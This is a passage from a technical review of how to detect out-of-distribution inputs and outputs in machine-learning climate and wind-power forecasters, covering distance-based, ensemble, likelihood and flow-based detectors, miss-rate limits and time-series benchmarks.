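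### Tests in a warmer climate

A climate model has to represent conditions that will last for decades and have not yet been recorded. Holding back a few years from the middle of the record tests this only weakly, because the years on either side are similar. The ACE2 climate model passes that test. But according to *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026), it predicted that the land would cool when researchers raised the temperature of the whole sea surface uniformly. In physics-based models the land warms, usually by more than the sea, so ACE2 got the direction of the change wrong.

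A related model, ACE2-SOM, failed to reproduce the response to an abrupt change in carbon dioxide. In the historical record, carbon dioxide and sea temperature rise together, which makes it hard for a network to learn their separate effects. The same paper introduces a successor that handles both experiments accurately. *Do machine learning climate models work in changing climate dynamics?* (2025) notes that even NeuralGCM, which is partly physical, has difficulty with extreme warming.

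Two other tests use real observations. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) applies both to models that estimate monthly rainfall from temperature, the height of the 500 hPa pressure level and the water in the air column. In the climate test, the models are trained on data from 1979 to 1988 and tested on data from 2019 to 2025. In the seasonal test, they are trained on the cooler season of every year and tested on the warmer one.

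The seasonal test can be run without waiting decades, and models that do better on it also tend to do better on the climate test. However, this relation becomes unreliable where the change in climate is small compared with the change between seasons. The seasonal test also only ranks models, so the best-ranked model may still have large errors in a warmer climate.

### Inputs that stay familiar as the climate warms

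One remedy is to express the inputs in a form that changes less with the climate. Suppose a model's training records include air at 30 °C and 70% relative humidity, which at normal pressure contains about 18.6 g of water vapour per kilogram. If the air warms by 4 °C and its relative humidity stays the same, it contains 23.4 g. If the model's input is the amount of water, that value may be absent from its training records, but if the input is relative humidity, the value is still 70%.

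*CERA* (2025) describes an earlier framework, from 2024, that replaces temperature and the amount of water vapour with relative humidity and the buoyancy of rising air. Experts have to choose these replacements, whereas CERA trains a network to find a suitable representation from inputs for both the present climate and one 4 °C warmer. A second network then learns to predict the outputs using only those from the present climate, which avoids the computationally demanding high-resolution simulations needed to produce warm-climate outputs.

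Both methods assume that the relation between the new inputs and the outputs stays the same as the climate warms. Weighted conformal prediction makes a similar assumption and can fail here for a similar reason. At 70% relative humidity, air at 34 °C holds about a quarter more water than air at 30 °C, so a storm can produce more rain. A model that receives only relative humidity lacks the information to predict that increase. The new inputs therefore need to be tested on at least a few warm-climate outputs, even if training didn't use any.

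For the invented wind farm, the engineers can do something equivalent by replacing wind speed and temperature in the model's inputs with the power carried by the wind per square metre, ½ρv³, where ρ is the density of the air. At −20 °C, colder than anything in the farm's records, a wind of 9 m/s carries about 510 watts per square metre. In standard air, a wind of 9.4 m/s carries the same power, and the records contain many such hours. The model can then treat the cold hour as familiar. That is right if the turbines are running normally, but the forecast will be badly wrong if there is ice on the blades.

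## Detecting inputs and outputs unlike the training data

A detector scores how unusual each case is and flags those that score above a cutoff. Engineers usually set the cutoff using ordinary cases, for example at the score that 1% of held-out hours exceed, because they have few or no examples of the conditions they want to catch. They can therefore choose the false-alarm rate, but the miss rate depends on whether an unfamiliar condition changes the quantity the detector measures.

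### Ranges and correlations

The simplest detector flags any input outside the bounding box of the training records. For 65 channels, it needs only 130 stored limits, a minimum and a maximum for each. Sanford, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection*, tried this detector in a climate model that switches off its learned part when inputs are unfamiliar. They note that the detector can't find irregularities inside the box.

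Suppose the invented wind farm measures wind speed at 120 m and 10 m, and the two speeds have a correlation of 0.95. A standardised reading of (1.5, −1.5) means the wind is 1.5 standard deviations above average at 120 m and 1.5 below average at 10 m. Each value is common on its own, so the pair falls inside the box, although the two speeds nearly always rise and fall together.

The squared Mahalanobis distance takes correlations into account:

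D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ is the list of averages and Σ is the covariance matrix. For two standardised inputs with correlation ρ, this becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

The reading (1.5, −1.5) gives 8.775 / 0.0975 = 90, while (1.5, 1.5) gives 2.3. If the speeds follow a normal distribution, 1% of hours give values above 9.2, so a detector with that cutoff flags the first reading and accepts the second.

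Both gauges may still be working. On a clear night the ground cools the air just above it, which can become almost still while the wind higher up stays strong. If the wind averages 8 m/s at 120 m and 4.5 m/s at 10 m, with standard deviations of 3 and 2 m/s, the flagged reading is 12.5 m/s at 120 m and 1.5 m/s at 10 m, which is possible on such a night. The turbines would run normally, and a forecast based mostly on the upper gauge could be right. But ice on the lower gauge could produce the same readings. The flag shows only that the combination is rare, so someone still has to find the cause, for instance by checking whether the air is warmer at 120 m than at 10 m, as it usually is on clear, calm nights.

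If the winds followed a normal distribution, the probability of a D² of 90 or more would be about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, so one such night in the records would show that they don't. A cutoff set from held-out hours is therefore safer than the theoretical 9.2.

The Mahalanobis distance takes little compute, about 4,000 multiplications per forecast for 65 channels. Its main weakness is that it describes the data with one centre and one ellipse, and the ellipse covers the gap left by the deleted icy hours. Channels that nearly duplicate each other also cause false alarms. With a correlation of 0.9999, a reading of (0.03, −0.03) has a D² of 18, so a change in how the software rounds readings could set off the detector.

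### Distance to stored records

A nearest-neighbour detector has no single centre. Its score is the distance from the new input to the closest training record,

s(x) = min_i ‖x − x_i‖,

or to the k-th closest. The k-th closest is safer if the cleaning was imperfect, because a single icy hour left in the records would make every similar hour look familiar. If the inputs include temperature and humidity, the detector can flag the icy morning, since no record lies nearby. The cost grows with the archive. Ten years of hourly records with 65 channels require 5.7 million subtractions per forecast, which is still fast on an ordinary computer, but a global weather model has millions of inputs and usually needs a compressed version of them.

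Distances also become less informative as the number of inputs grows. With 65 independent standardised channels, two ordinary records are typically 11.4 apart, give or take 1. If one channel is wrong by five standard deviations, the typical distance rises only to 12.4, because ordinary variation in the other 64 channels hides an error that is obvious in that channel alone.

Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma adapted the method in 2021 for models that predict a quantity across a map. They multiply each standardised input by its importance in the trained model, so that irrelevant inputs hardly count, and compute a dissimilarity index:

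DI(x) = (distance to the nearest training record) / (average distance between training records).

The "area of applicability" is the set of inputs whose index is below a cutoff. To find the cutoff, the method divides the training records into groups and computes each record's index using only the other groups. The cutoff is the largest of these values after removing outliers. Within the area, the model's cross-validation error should be a fair guide to its accuracy. For the wind farm, the groups would have to be separate periods. If the engineers assigned hours to groups at random, most hours would have a near-identical adjacent hour in another group, and the cutoff would be so low that the detector would flag much of the following year.

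The importance weights can fail on the icy morning. In records without ice, humidity does little to improve the forecast, so its weight is close to zero. The morning then looks like any dry, frosty, windy hour. The weights measure which inputs mattered in the training data, but other inputs may matter in new conditions.

A one-class support vector machine replaces the closest record with a weighted sum over selected records. It accepts an input if

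Σ α_i exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²) ≥ ν.

The fitting procedure sets most of the weights α_i to zero, and the records with positive weights are the support vectors. With γ = 0.5, a support vector contributes 61% of its maximum to an input at distance 1 and 1% at distance 3. A small γ gives a broad, smooth region that may cover gaps in the data, while a large γ gives a tight region that excludes many ordinary cases. Engineers have little to guide their choice of γ without examples of unfamiliar conditions.

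The amount of computation depends on the number of support vectors, which Sanford and colleagues limited to one in 10,000 training samples. They set ν to the lowest score in the training set, so the detector accepts every training sample. Their climate simulations were much more accurate with this detector than with the box. The same limit would allow only eight support vectors from the farm's ten years of records, too few to describe the weather, but a small forecaster can use far more.

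### Rebuilding the input

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input to a few numbers and then rebuilds it. The detector scores each input x by its reconstruction error ‖x − r(x)‖², where r(x) is the rebuilt input. A network trained only on ordinary inputs should rebuild unusual ones badly. This method requires training and running a second network.

A very simple version for the two wind speeds stores only their average and rebuilds both speeds as that average. It turns (1.5, −1.5) into (0, 0), an error of 4.5, compared with an average of 0.05 in ordinary hours. The table compares this method with the box and the Mahalanobis distance, assuming that each speed's recorded range is −3 to 3 and that thresholds of D² = 9.2 and a reconstruction error of 0.33 each flag 1% of ordinary hours.

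| Standardised reading | Box | D² | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5), a windy hour | Accepts | 2.3, accepts | 0, accepts |
| (1.5, −1.5), a clear night or an iced gauge | Accepts | 90, flags | 4.5, flags |
| (5, 5), an extreme storm | Flags | 25.6, flags | 0, accepts |
| (0, 0), both gauges stuck at their averages | Accepts | 0, accepts | 0, accepts |

The storm passes the reconstruction test because its two speeds have the usual relation to each other, although both are higher than usual. Larger autoencoders can fail in the same way when an unfamiliar input follows the patterns they use for compression. No detector in the table catches the stuck gauges, which can be detected only from a history of readings.

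### Disagreement between models

Instead of examining the input, engineers can train several forecasters with different random starting values and measure how far their forecasts ŷ₁ to ŷ_K spread around their average ȳ:

s(x) = (1/K) Σ (ŷ_k − ȳ)².

Training makes the K models give similar forecasts for inputs like the training data, but their forecasts may differ more for other inputs. The score is the variance of the forecasts. Forecasts of 93, 94 and 95 MW have a score of 0.7 MW², while forecasts of 40, 75 and 95 MW have a score of 517 MW². The method requires training K models and running all of them every hour.

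Models trained on the same records can also make the same mistake. On the icy morning, all three forecasters will probably predict about 95 MW, an example of the problem Li and colleagues describe.

*Estimating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with a Single Model* (2024) presents HyperDM, a method that aims to reduce the computation an ensemble needs. HyperDM trains one network to generate the weights of another, so a single training run supplies a whole ensemble. It treats only the disagreement between models as a sign of unfamiliar input, separating it from the spread that each model predicts because the weather itself is uncertain. The researchers trained it on January temperature maps and then drew an artificial hot spot over northeastern Canada. HyperDM located the hot spot more accurately than an ensemble of ten separately trained models, which took about eight times as long to train.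 A method that needs less computation, randomly switching off parts of one network, missed the hot spot and highlighted the central United States instead. The researchers compared the maps by eye and used only one artificial anomaly, so the result is weak evidence about real weather.

### Why likelihood can favour unfamiliar data

A more ambitious approach trains a model of the inputs' probability density p(x) and flags inputs with low density, or "likelihood". For images, researchers often use a normalizing flow, a network that turns each input x into a point z by a reversible calculation. The points z should follow a standard normal distribution, so

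log p(x) = log p_normal(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|,

where the last term corrects for how much the calculation stretches space near x.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that using low likelihood to detect unfamiliar inputs can fail completely. They trained a flow, a type of generative model, on photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it pictures of house numbers. The house numbers needed 2.39 bits per colour value, against 3.46 for new photographs of animals and vehicles, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. A flow trained on clothing similarly gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give the photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers. Two other kinds of generative model behaved in the same way.

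Detectors are often judged by their AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar case as more unusual than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports an AUROC below 0.1 for likelihood on the photographs and house numbers, which means it ranks the unfamiliar case as less unusual over 90% of the time.

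The wind farm's stuck gauge shows how this can happen without any fault in the density model. Suppose the model treats each hourly change in wind speed as an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero, so the most likely change is zero. In an ordinary 96-hour history, each of the 95 changes lowers the log density by ½ on average compared with no change. The stuck gauge records no changes, so its history has a log density 47.5 higher than an ordinary one, which makes it about 4 × 10²⁰ times as dense. A detector that flags low density would therefore miss the broken gauge.

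The review *Machine Learning* (2025) explains that in many dimensions, nearly all ordinary cases lie some way from the point of highest density, so an unfamiliar case closer to that point can have a higher density than the training data. The Mahalanobis distance has the same weakness because it measures density under a normal distribution. If a logging system fills in 65 missing readings with their averages, the distance is zero. One remedy is a typicality test, which would catch the stuck gauge because it flags unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones.

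Kim and Yoon start from an equation that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem published in 2022. With P for the training distribution, Q for the unfamiliar one and p for the model, the average log-likelihood of P minus that of Q is

KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P).

KL measures how badly the model p fits each distribution, and the entropy H measures how varied the distribution is. A good model makes KL(P‖p) small for the training data P and KL(Q‖p) large for unfamiliar data Q, which favours the training data. But if the unfamiliar data are much less varied, H(Q) − H(P) is negative and can outweigh the difference in fit. For example, images of house numbers vary less than photographs of animals, and readings from a stuck gauge vary less than real wind measurements.

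Their remedy adds random noise to each input before computing its likelihood, with more noise for inputs less similar to stored features of the training images. It corrected the order on ten pairs of image collections. But it worked about as well when they discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise, which suggests that the detection comes from the comparison with stored features and that the likelihood adds little.

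Two other papers explain why flows and similar models assign high likelihood to unfamiliar inputs. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, show that flows mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate, which is much the same in any smooth picture. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain why a flow never generates these unfamiliar pictures despite their high likelihood. A region can have a very high density but almost no probability if it is thin enough, just as a sheet of gold foil is dense but weighs little. Their detector therefore also estimates the number of directions in which the model's data can vary near an input, and accepts the input only if both this number and the likelihood are high. For example, a stuck gauge's history can vary in only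 one direction, the value at which the gauge sticks, whereas a real history can vary at every hour.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that density can fail to identify unusual inputs even when the model's density is exactly right, because density, like the high-density region, depends on how engineers express the inputs. Suppose the density of wind speeds at the farm is 0.03 per m/s at 1 m/s and 0.09 at 8 m/s, so 8 m/s is three times as dense. If the engineers use the cube of the speed instead, they must divide each density by 3v². The densities become 0.01 and 0.0005, and 1 m/s is now about 20 times as dense. The ranking has reversed, although the weather and the information are the same. Le Lan and Dinh also show that a suitable change of scale can give every input the same density, so the typicality test fails too.

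Other remedies divide the likelihood by that of a second, more general model, or adjust it for how much a standard compression program can shrink the input. Rescaling the data multiplies both models' densities by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. However, choosing the second model requires an assumption about what unfamiliar data look like. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that all these methods reduce the evidence to one or a few numbers, and *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still ranks generative models below dedicated discriminative ones.

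Some forecasters may not have this problem. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) tested 47 tabular datasets and found that unfamiliar cases rarely got higher likelihoods than familiar ones, which it attributes to tabular data having fewer dimensions and weaker correlations than images. A forecaster that uses a dozen readings from the current hour has similar inputs. But one that uses 96 hourly readings from each of 65 channels takes in 6,240 numbers, many of them strongly correlated, so its input is more like an image.

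### Diverging Flows: a forecaster trained to signal unfamiliar inputs

*Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret, February 2026) presents Diverging Flows, a method that builds detection into the forecaster. It starts from flow matching, in which a forecaster turns random noise into a forecast through many small steps. At each step, a network that also receives the current weather sets the direction and speed of movement. In training, the target for noise x₀ and recorded outcome x₁ is always the straight-line velocity x₁ − x₀. A network trained this way tends to produce smooth, nearly straight paths even for impossible weather, so the shape of the path can't be used to detect such inputs.

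The method adds artificial bad inputs to the training. For each real temperature map, the program searches for the small change, up to about 5 °C at any point, that most increases the error in the velocity. One penalty then pushes the velocity for the altered map away from the target until its error exceeds the real map's by a set margin. A second penalty does the same for the velocity's direction. Paths for familiar inputs stay nearly straight, while those for unfamiliar inputs should be crooked. The score adds up the gaps between the actual path and a straight line joining its ends. For a path from 0 to 10, the straight line is at 5 halfway, so a path that passes through 5.2 there has a gap of 0.2, and one that passes through 9 has a gap of 4. Computing the score makes a forecast take about 0.8% longer.

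The weather test used ERA5 temperature maps of 64 by 64 points and forecasts made six hours ahead. Tsakonas and colleagues created the unfamiliar inputs by inserting artificial hot spots into historically cold regions.

| Detector | AUROC on the hot spots |
|---|---|
| Likelihood under ordinary flow matching | 0.512 |
| Path score on ordinary flow matching | 0.599 |
| Disagreement among three ordinary models | 0.863 |
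| Diverging Flows | 0.991 |
| DiffPath-6D, a detector with its own separate model | 0.993 |

With a cutoff meant to accept 95% of ordinary maps, Diverging Flows accepted 1.6% of the hot spots. The paper calls this a "false positive rate", but in detection it is usually called the miss rate. The model's forecasts were about as accurate as those of ordinary flow matching, but less accurate than those of the ensemble of three. Its built-in detection was no better than DiffPath, a good separate detector, but it means engineers don't have to train and run a second model.

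The anomalies were very artificial. Real heat spreads through the surrounding air, so a hot patch pasted into a cold region breaks the usual pattern of the map. The altered maps used in training also contained artificial temperature changes, so the test resembled the training. The detector also perfectly separated weather maps from handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and random noise, but none of these looks like a temperature map. The experiments don't support Tsakonas and colleagues' broad claim that the network learns to verify physical validity. A better test would use real weather withheld from training, for example by training on winters and testing on a summer heatwave.

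The results also depend on tuning. The AUROC fell to about 0.7 when the margin for the velocity error was 1 or 10 instead of 200, and to 0.64 when the alterations could be eight times as large as in the main experiment. Forecast accuracy on ordinary maps hardly changed, so someone with no examples of the unfamiliar condition could not easily tell a good setting from a bad one.

The paper's theorem, the "Geometric Divergence Guarantee", is also narrower than its name suggests. It proves that if the velocity departs from a straight path by a certain amount, the path must bend by a corresponding amount, but not that an unfamiliar input will make the velocity depart at all. Training encourages such departures near the altered maps, but elsewhere the only evidence for them is from the tests.

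### Checks on the forecast itself

Output checks don't require a model of the inputs. One such check is the conservation residual, the amount by which a forecast violates a balance. If the reservoir should gain 72,000 m³ in an hour and the forecast gain is 90,000 m³, the residual is 18,000 m³. The cutoff should be based on residuals from ordinary hours rather than set at zero, because leaks and unmeasured flows produce a residual even in correct records. An unusually small residual can also be a warning, because the model may have smoothed away real variation.

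A check against climatology compares the forecast with past weather at the same place and time of year:

s = |ŷ − m| / σ,

where m and σ are the average and standard deviation for that place and date. If the average for a July afternoon is 24 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C, a forecast of 38 °C has a score of 3.5. This check catches absurd forecasts but also flags correct forecasts of record heat. It misses forecasts that are wrongly ordinary, such as FourCastNet's weak versions of category 5 storms.

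Comparing the learned forecast with a physics-based one can catch errors of this kind if the physics-based model predicts the strong storm. Suppose the two forecasts of the farm's output have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviations of 6 and 8 MW. Their difference then has a standard deviation of 10 MW, so a cutoff of 26 MW flags 1% of ordinary hours. The flag doesn't show which forecast is wrong, and the comparison can miss errors that both forecasts share. A physical calculation that converts wind speed to power but doesn't account for ice would also predict about 95 MW on the icy morning, and both forecasts would follow the stuck gauge.

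A bounding layer can hide a warning sign from all these checks. Suppose the farm's network produces a raw value of 140 MW for an input unlike anything in its records, and the last layer cuts it to 100 MW. The delivered forecast then looks like one for any other windy hour. Chapman and colleagues found slow drift by examining raw values. Raw values may also help to reveal single unfamiliar inputs, but this is an inference that they did not test. Engineers can test it on their own forecaster by logging the raw values, which takes almost no effort.

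They should compare each raw value with those from ordinary hours, rather than with the physical limit. In a model trained with a ReLU, such as AIFS Single, strongly negative raw rainfall is normal in dry places. For the farm, a raw value of −3 MW on a calm night may be routine, while −20 MW may never have occurred in training. This comparison doesn't help on the icy morning, when the raw value is an ordinary 95 MW.

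### When the training data are not available

Engineers who use a forecaster built by someone else often can't see its training records. This is a small problem for many weather models, because they are trained on ERA5, which is public. A company that won't release its records might still release their averages and covariances. For 65 channels, that is 2,210 numbers, which are enough to build a Mahalanobis detector but reveal little about any single hour.

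If even these are unavailable, the engineers can collect inputs during a trial period in which the forecasts prove accurate, and use them as the reference. The detector then flags conditions that the forecaster has not handled successfully at this site, which may be more useful than knowing what was in the training data. However, after a trial from May to September, the detector would treat every winter hour as unfamiliar, even if the training data included many winters. Output checks and comparisons between independently built forecasters also work without the training data.

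The detector of Kamkari and colleagues needs only a pretrained generative model, but that model must estimate the probability of the inputs. Most generative forecasters instead estimate the probability of tomorrow's weather given today's, so they can assign a high likelihood to tomorrow's forecast even if today's input is impossible. In the hot-spot test, ordinary flow matching gave this kind of conditional likelihood, which did no better than guessing.

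### What the guarantees cover

Conformal p-values turn any score into a detector with a limited false-alarm rate. The engineers compute the scores of n ordinary cases that they kept out of training. A new case with score s gets

p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1),

and the detector flags it if p is at most α. With 199 held-out hours, three of which have scores at least as high as the new one, p = 4/200 = 0.02, so a detector with α = 0.05 flags the hour. If the new case is exchangeable with the held-out ones, the chance of a false alarm is at most α, by the same ranking argument as for conformal intervals. Tsakonas and colleagues set their cutoff in this way. If the engineers calibrate in summer, the guarantee doesn't cover winter, when there may be far more false alarms.

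False alarms add up when a system tests many cases. At α = 0.05, a network of 1,000 weather stations would produce about 50 each time it ran the test in ordinary weather. Bates, Candès and colleagues proved in 2023 that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for multiple tests, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flags when applied to conformal p-values. Their proof requires the cases to be independent, but the weather at neighbouring stations is correlated.

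None of this limits how many unusual hours the detector misses. Suppose the score is a random number unrelated to the weather. Its p-values are still valid, and with α = 0.05 the detector flags 5% of ordinary hours, as guaranteed, but it misses 95% of icy hours.

Robustness certificates give a different guarantee. An image classifier should have low confidence on pictures unlike its training data. In 2020, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein published a method that uses interval arithmetic to prove an upper limit on the classifier's confidence for a given unfamiliar picture. The limit holds for every small change to the picture, whether it comes from noise or an adversary.

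The two-height detector can be certified without a verifier. The reading (1.5, −1.5) has a D² of 90. If each standardised speed changes by up to 1, D² stays at or above 10, the value at (0.5, −0.5). Since the cutoff is 9.2, the detector flags every reading within that range. The certificate doesn't cover readings outside it, such as those from two gauges stuck at their averages, where D² is zero.

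No detector can guarantee a limit on its miss rate for every unknown condition without assumptions about those conditions. If the wind farm measures only wind speed, icy and ordinary hours can have identical inputs, and no detector can then flag icy hours at a higher rate than ordinary ones. Engineers can measure a miss rate only for specific unfamiliar conditions that they have chosen and collected examples of.

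## Measuring how often the detectors miss

A detector's miss rate depends on its cutoff and on the unfamiliar cases it has to catch. Most papers avoid choosing a cutoff by reporting AUROC, which summarises how well the detector ranks unfamiliar cases above ordinary ones. Many also report FPR95, usually defined as the share of unfamiliar cases the detector accepts when its cutoff is set to accept 95% of ordinary cases. Defined this way, FPR95 is the miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

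The "FPR" in FPR95 stands for "false positive rate". The positive answer here is "ordinary", so a false positive is an unfamiliar case that the detector accepts. Papers that use "unfamiliar" as the positive answer may use FPR95 for the false-alarm rate at the cutoff that catches 95% of unfamiliar cases. An FPR95 of 20% can therefore mean that the detector misses 20% of unfamiliar cases and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones, or that it misses 5% and wrongly flags 20%.

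### How a high AUROC can hide misses

Suppose every icy hour at the invented wind farm gets the same score, and 6% of ordinary hours score higher. An icy hour then outranks 94% of ordinary hours, so the AUROC is 0.94. But a cutoff that flags 5% of ordinary hours lies above the icy score, so the detector misses every icy hour.

Real scores are more spread out. If the scores of ordinary and unfamiliar cases follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and their averages are d standard deviations apart, then

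AUROC = Φ(d/√2) and miss rate = Φ(z − d),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The cutoff z is 1.645 for 5% false alarms and 2.326 for 1%.

| AUROC | Misses at 5% false alarms | Misses at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 68% | 87% |
| 0.90 | 43% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 17% |

AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare the unfamiliar cases are. If 200 of the farm's 8,760 hours are icy, a detector that misses 25% of icy hours and falsely flags 5% of ordinary ones catches 150 icy hours and flags 428 ordinary ones, so only about a quarter of its flags are right. In a test with equal numbers of icy and ordinary hours, 94% of its flags would be right, but its AUROC would be the same.

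### The limit on single inputs

The total variation distance δ limits how far a detector's catch rate can exceed its false-alarm rate α. For the miss rate β, this means

α + β ≥ 1 − δ.

When the distance δ is 0.3 and the false-alarm rate is 5%, a detector misses at least 65% of the shifted inputs. Its AUROC cannot exceed 1 − (1 − δ)²/2, which is 0.755 in this case. These limits apply to any algorithm that judges each input alone.

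The inequality can also be used to check how demanding a published test was. Diverging Flows missed 1.6% of artificial hot spots with about 5% false alarms. This is possible only if the distance was at least 0.93, which means the hot spots hardly overlapped with ordinary maps.

### Why pooling many inputs helps

Suppose a detector reaches the limit, flagging 5% of ordinary hours and 35% of shifted ones. On average, it raises 1.2 flags in 24 ordinary hours and 8.4 in 24 shifted hours. If the hours are independent, a monitor that sounds an alarm on any day with at least four flags gives a false alarm on 3% of ordinary days and misses 1.3% of shifted days. The limit still holds for whole days, but the distance between ordinary and shifted days is at least 0.95.

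Consecutive hours are not independent, so evidence builds up more slowly than it would if they were. The shift also has to last long enough to be detected, so a monitor that requires four hourly flags cannot catch ice that stops the turbines for three hours.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, removes the need for a fixed window. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, include it among eight detectors for systems that act step by step. It adds up how far a quantity e, such as the forecast error, exceeds its ordinary average ν:

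gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k).

The allowance k makes the sum fall back towards zero in ordinary conditions. Suppose the errors are independent and normal, k is half a standard deviation, and the alarm sounds when g passes five standard deviations. False alarms occur about once in 930 hours. If a drifting gauge raises the average error by one standard deviation, the alarm sounds after about 10 hours on average. A cutoff on single errors with the same false-alarm rate would take about 52 hours.

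A test of such a monitor should therefore report the delay as well as the miss rate. Mittag and colleagues also compare each score after a fault begins with scores from undisturbed runs at the same time step. Otherwise, a score that rises during every run would seem to detect faults that begin late. In their test on a simulated lunar lander, several detectors recognised corrupted observations and sudden changes of regime well, but delayed observations and changes in how the lander responded to its controls were hard to detect.

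### What ordinary data alone can teach

The limit on single inputs applies even to someone who knows both distributions exactly, but engineers usually have only ordinary data. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends a 2022 paper on when such data are enough. Detection is learnable in this sense if an algorithm trained only on ordinary cases can, given enough of them, get as close as desired to the lowest error possible for its type of detector. The same algorithm must do this for every pair of ordinary and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

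If every pair is possible, detection is not learnable, because the distributions may overlap. Suppose a combination of frost and humidity occurs in 10% of ordinary hours and 50% of icy ones. If 1% of next winter's hours are icy, flagging the combination catches 5 icy hours per 1,000 and causes 99 false alarms, so not flagging it leads to fewer errors. If half the hours are icy, flagging it catches 250 and causes 50 false alarms. The training records are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can learn from them which rule to use. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC. It doesn't depend on the share of icy hours, but different unfamiliar conditions require different rankings.

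Detection can be unlearnable even without overlap, because any finite set of records has gaps and the unfamiliar cases could lie in any of them. Fang and colleagues prove that, for standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. This helps little in practice, since 65 channels with 100 possible readings each allow 10^130 different inputs. They conclude that we shouldn't expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

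Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach more optimistic results by relaxing the definition of learnability. Their algorithm may decide from the data when it has enough records, with no limit fixed in advance. Detection can still be unlearnable when the distributions of ordinary and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But it is learnable if the two kinds of input are separated by a gap wider than a known distance τ. The detector then accepts an input only if it lies within τ of a training record. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the records fill the ordinary region. Detection is also learnable without such a gap if the distributions do not overlap and the probability density of either one changes gradually enough.

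Neither assumption can be relied on at the wind farm. Ice forms gradually as the air gets colder and damper, so wind, temperature and humidity readings from icy and ordinary hours lie close together and probably overlap. Adding readings from a sensor that detects ice on the blades could create the gap between icy and ordinary hours that the theorem requires.

### Miss rates on time series

The tests closest to forecasting involve classifiers, which take a recording from one or more sensors and assign it a type, such as a particular hand gesture. In *TS-OOD*, Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025) used 13 datasets, including movement and road traffic data. They trained on half the types in each dataset and treated the other half as unfamiliar, so both halves came from the same sensors.

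Most of the detectors did badly. Gungor and colleagues tried seven ways of altering the training data, and the best of these gave an average AUROC of 0.634 across detectors on selected datasets. They report no miss rates. If every dataset had this AUROC and the scores were normally distributed, as in the table above, the detectors would miss 88% of unfamiliar recordings at a 5% false-alarm rate. If they were perfect on about a quarter of the datasets and no better than chance on the rest, they would miss 70% at the same false-alarm rate. Detectors that modelled the network's internal features did better than those that used its confidence.

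Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026) report miss rates in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They used 158 datasets, treating each in turn as ordinary and all the others as unfamiliar. "Near" cases come from the same kind of measurement as the ordinary data, such as another set of heart recordings, and "far" cases from a different kind. Their detector, HyperTF, uses both the signal over time and its frequencies. The table gives the results for near cases, with misses measured at a 5% false-alarm rate.

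| Detector | One channel: AUROC | One channel: misses | Several channels: AUROC | Several channels: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence | 0.545 | 67.0% | 0.552 | 62.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance on internal features | 0.919 | 15.8% | 0.876 | 18.2% |
| HyperTF | 0.939 | 12.9% | 0.978 | 6.1% |
| HyperTF, trained with examples of outliers | 0.941 | 12.6% | 0.982 | 4.9% |

AUROC and the miss rate can rank detectors differently. On near cases with several channels, CIDER had a higher AUROC than KNN+ (0.927 against 0.916) but missed more (13.8% against 12.3%).

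HyperTF usually did better on far cases, missing 0.2 to 14% depending on the kind of measurement. The classifier's confidence could do worse than chance. On audio with several channels its AUROC was 0.148, so the network was usually more confident about unfamiliar recordings than about ordinary ones.

Lunardi and colleagues also trained some detectors with examples of outliers. They used far examples in training when testing on near cases, and the reverse, so that no detector was tested on the kind of shift it was trained on. A standard method that trains the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on outliers raised the confidence detector's miss rate on near cases with several channels from 63% to 76%. Training a detector on known faults may therefore not help it detect other faults.

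The two studies disagree about which test is realistic. Gungor and colleagues think that using another dataset as the unfamiliar data makes the test too easy, because recordings from different sources differ in many irrelevant ways. Lunardi and colleagues reply that splitting a single dataset assumes identical sensors and conditions, whereas real shifts often involve new equipment or processing. The icy hours at the wind farm come from the same gauges as the ordinary ones, so splitting a single dataset is the more relevant test for them. Testing across datasets is more relevant if the operators move the forecaster to another farm or replace its instruments. HyperTF's 6.1% miss rate also applies only when the average distance between ordinary and unfamiliar data is at least 0.89, and hours with light icing may differ far less from ordinary ones.

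### Medical records and images

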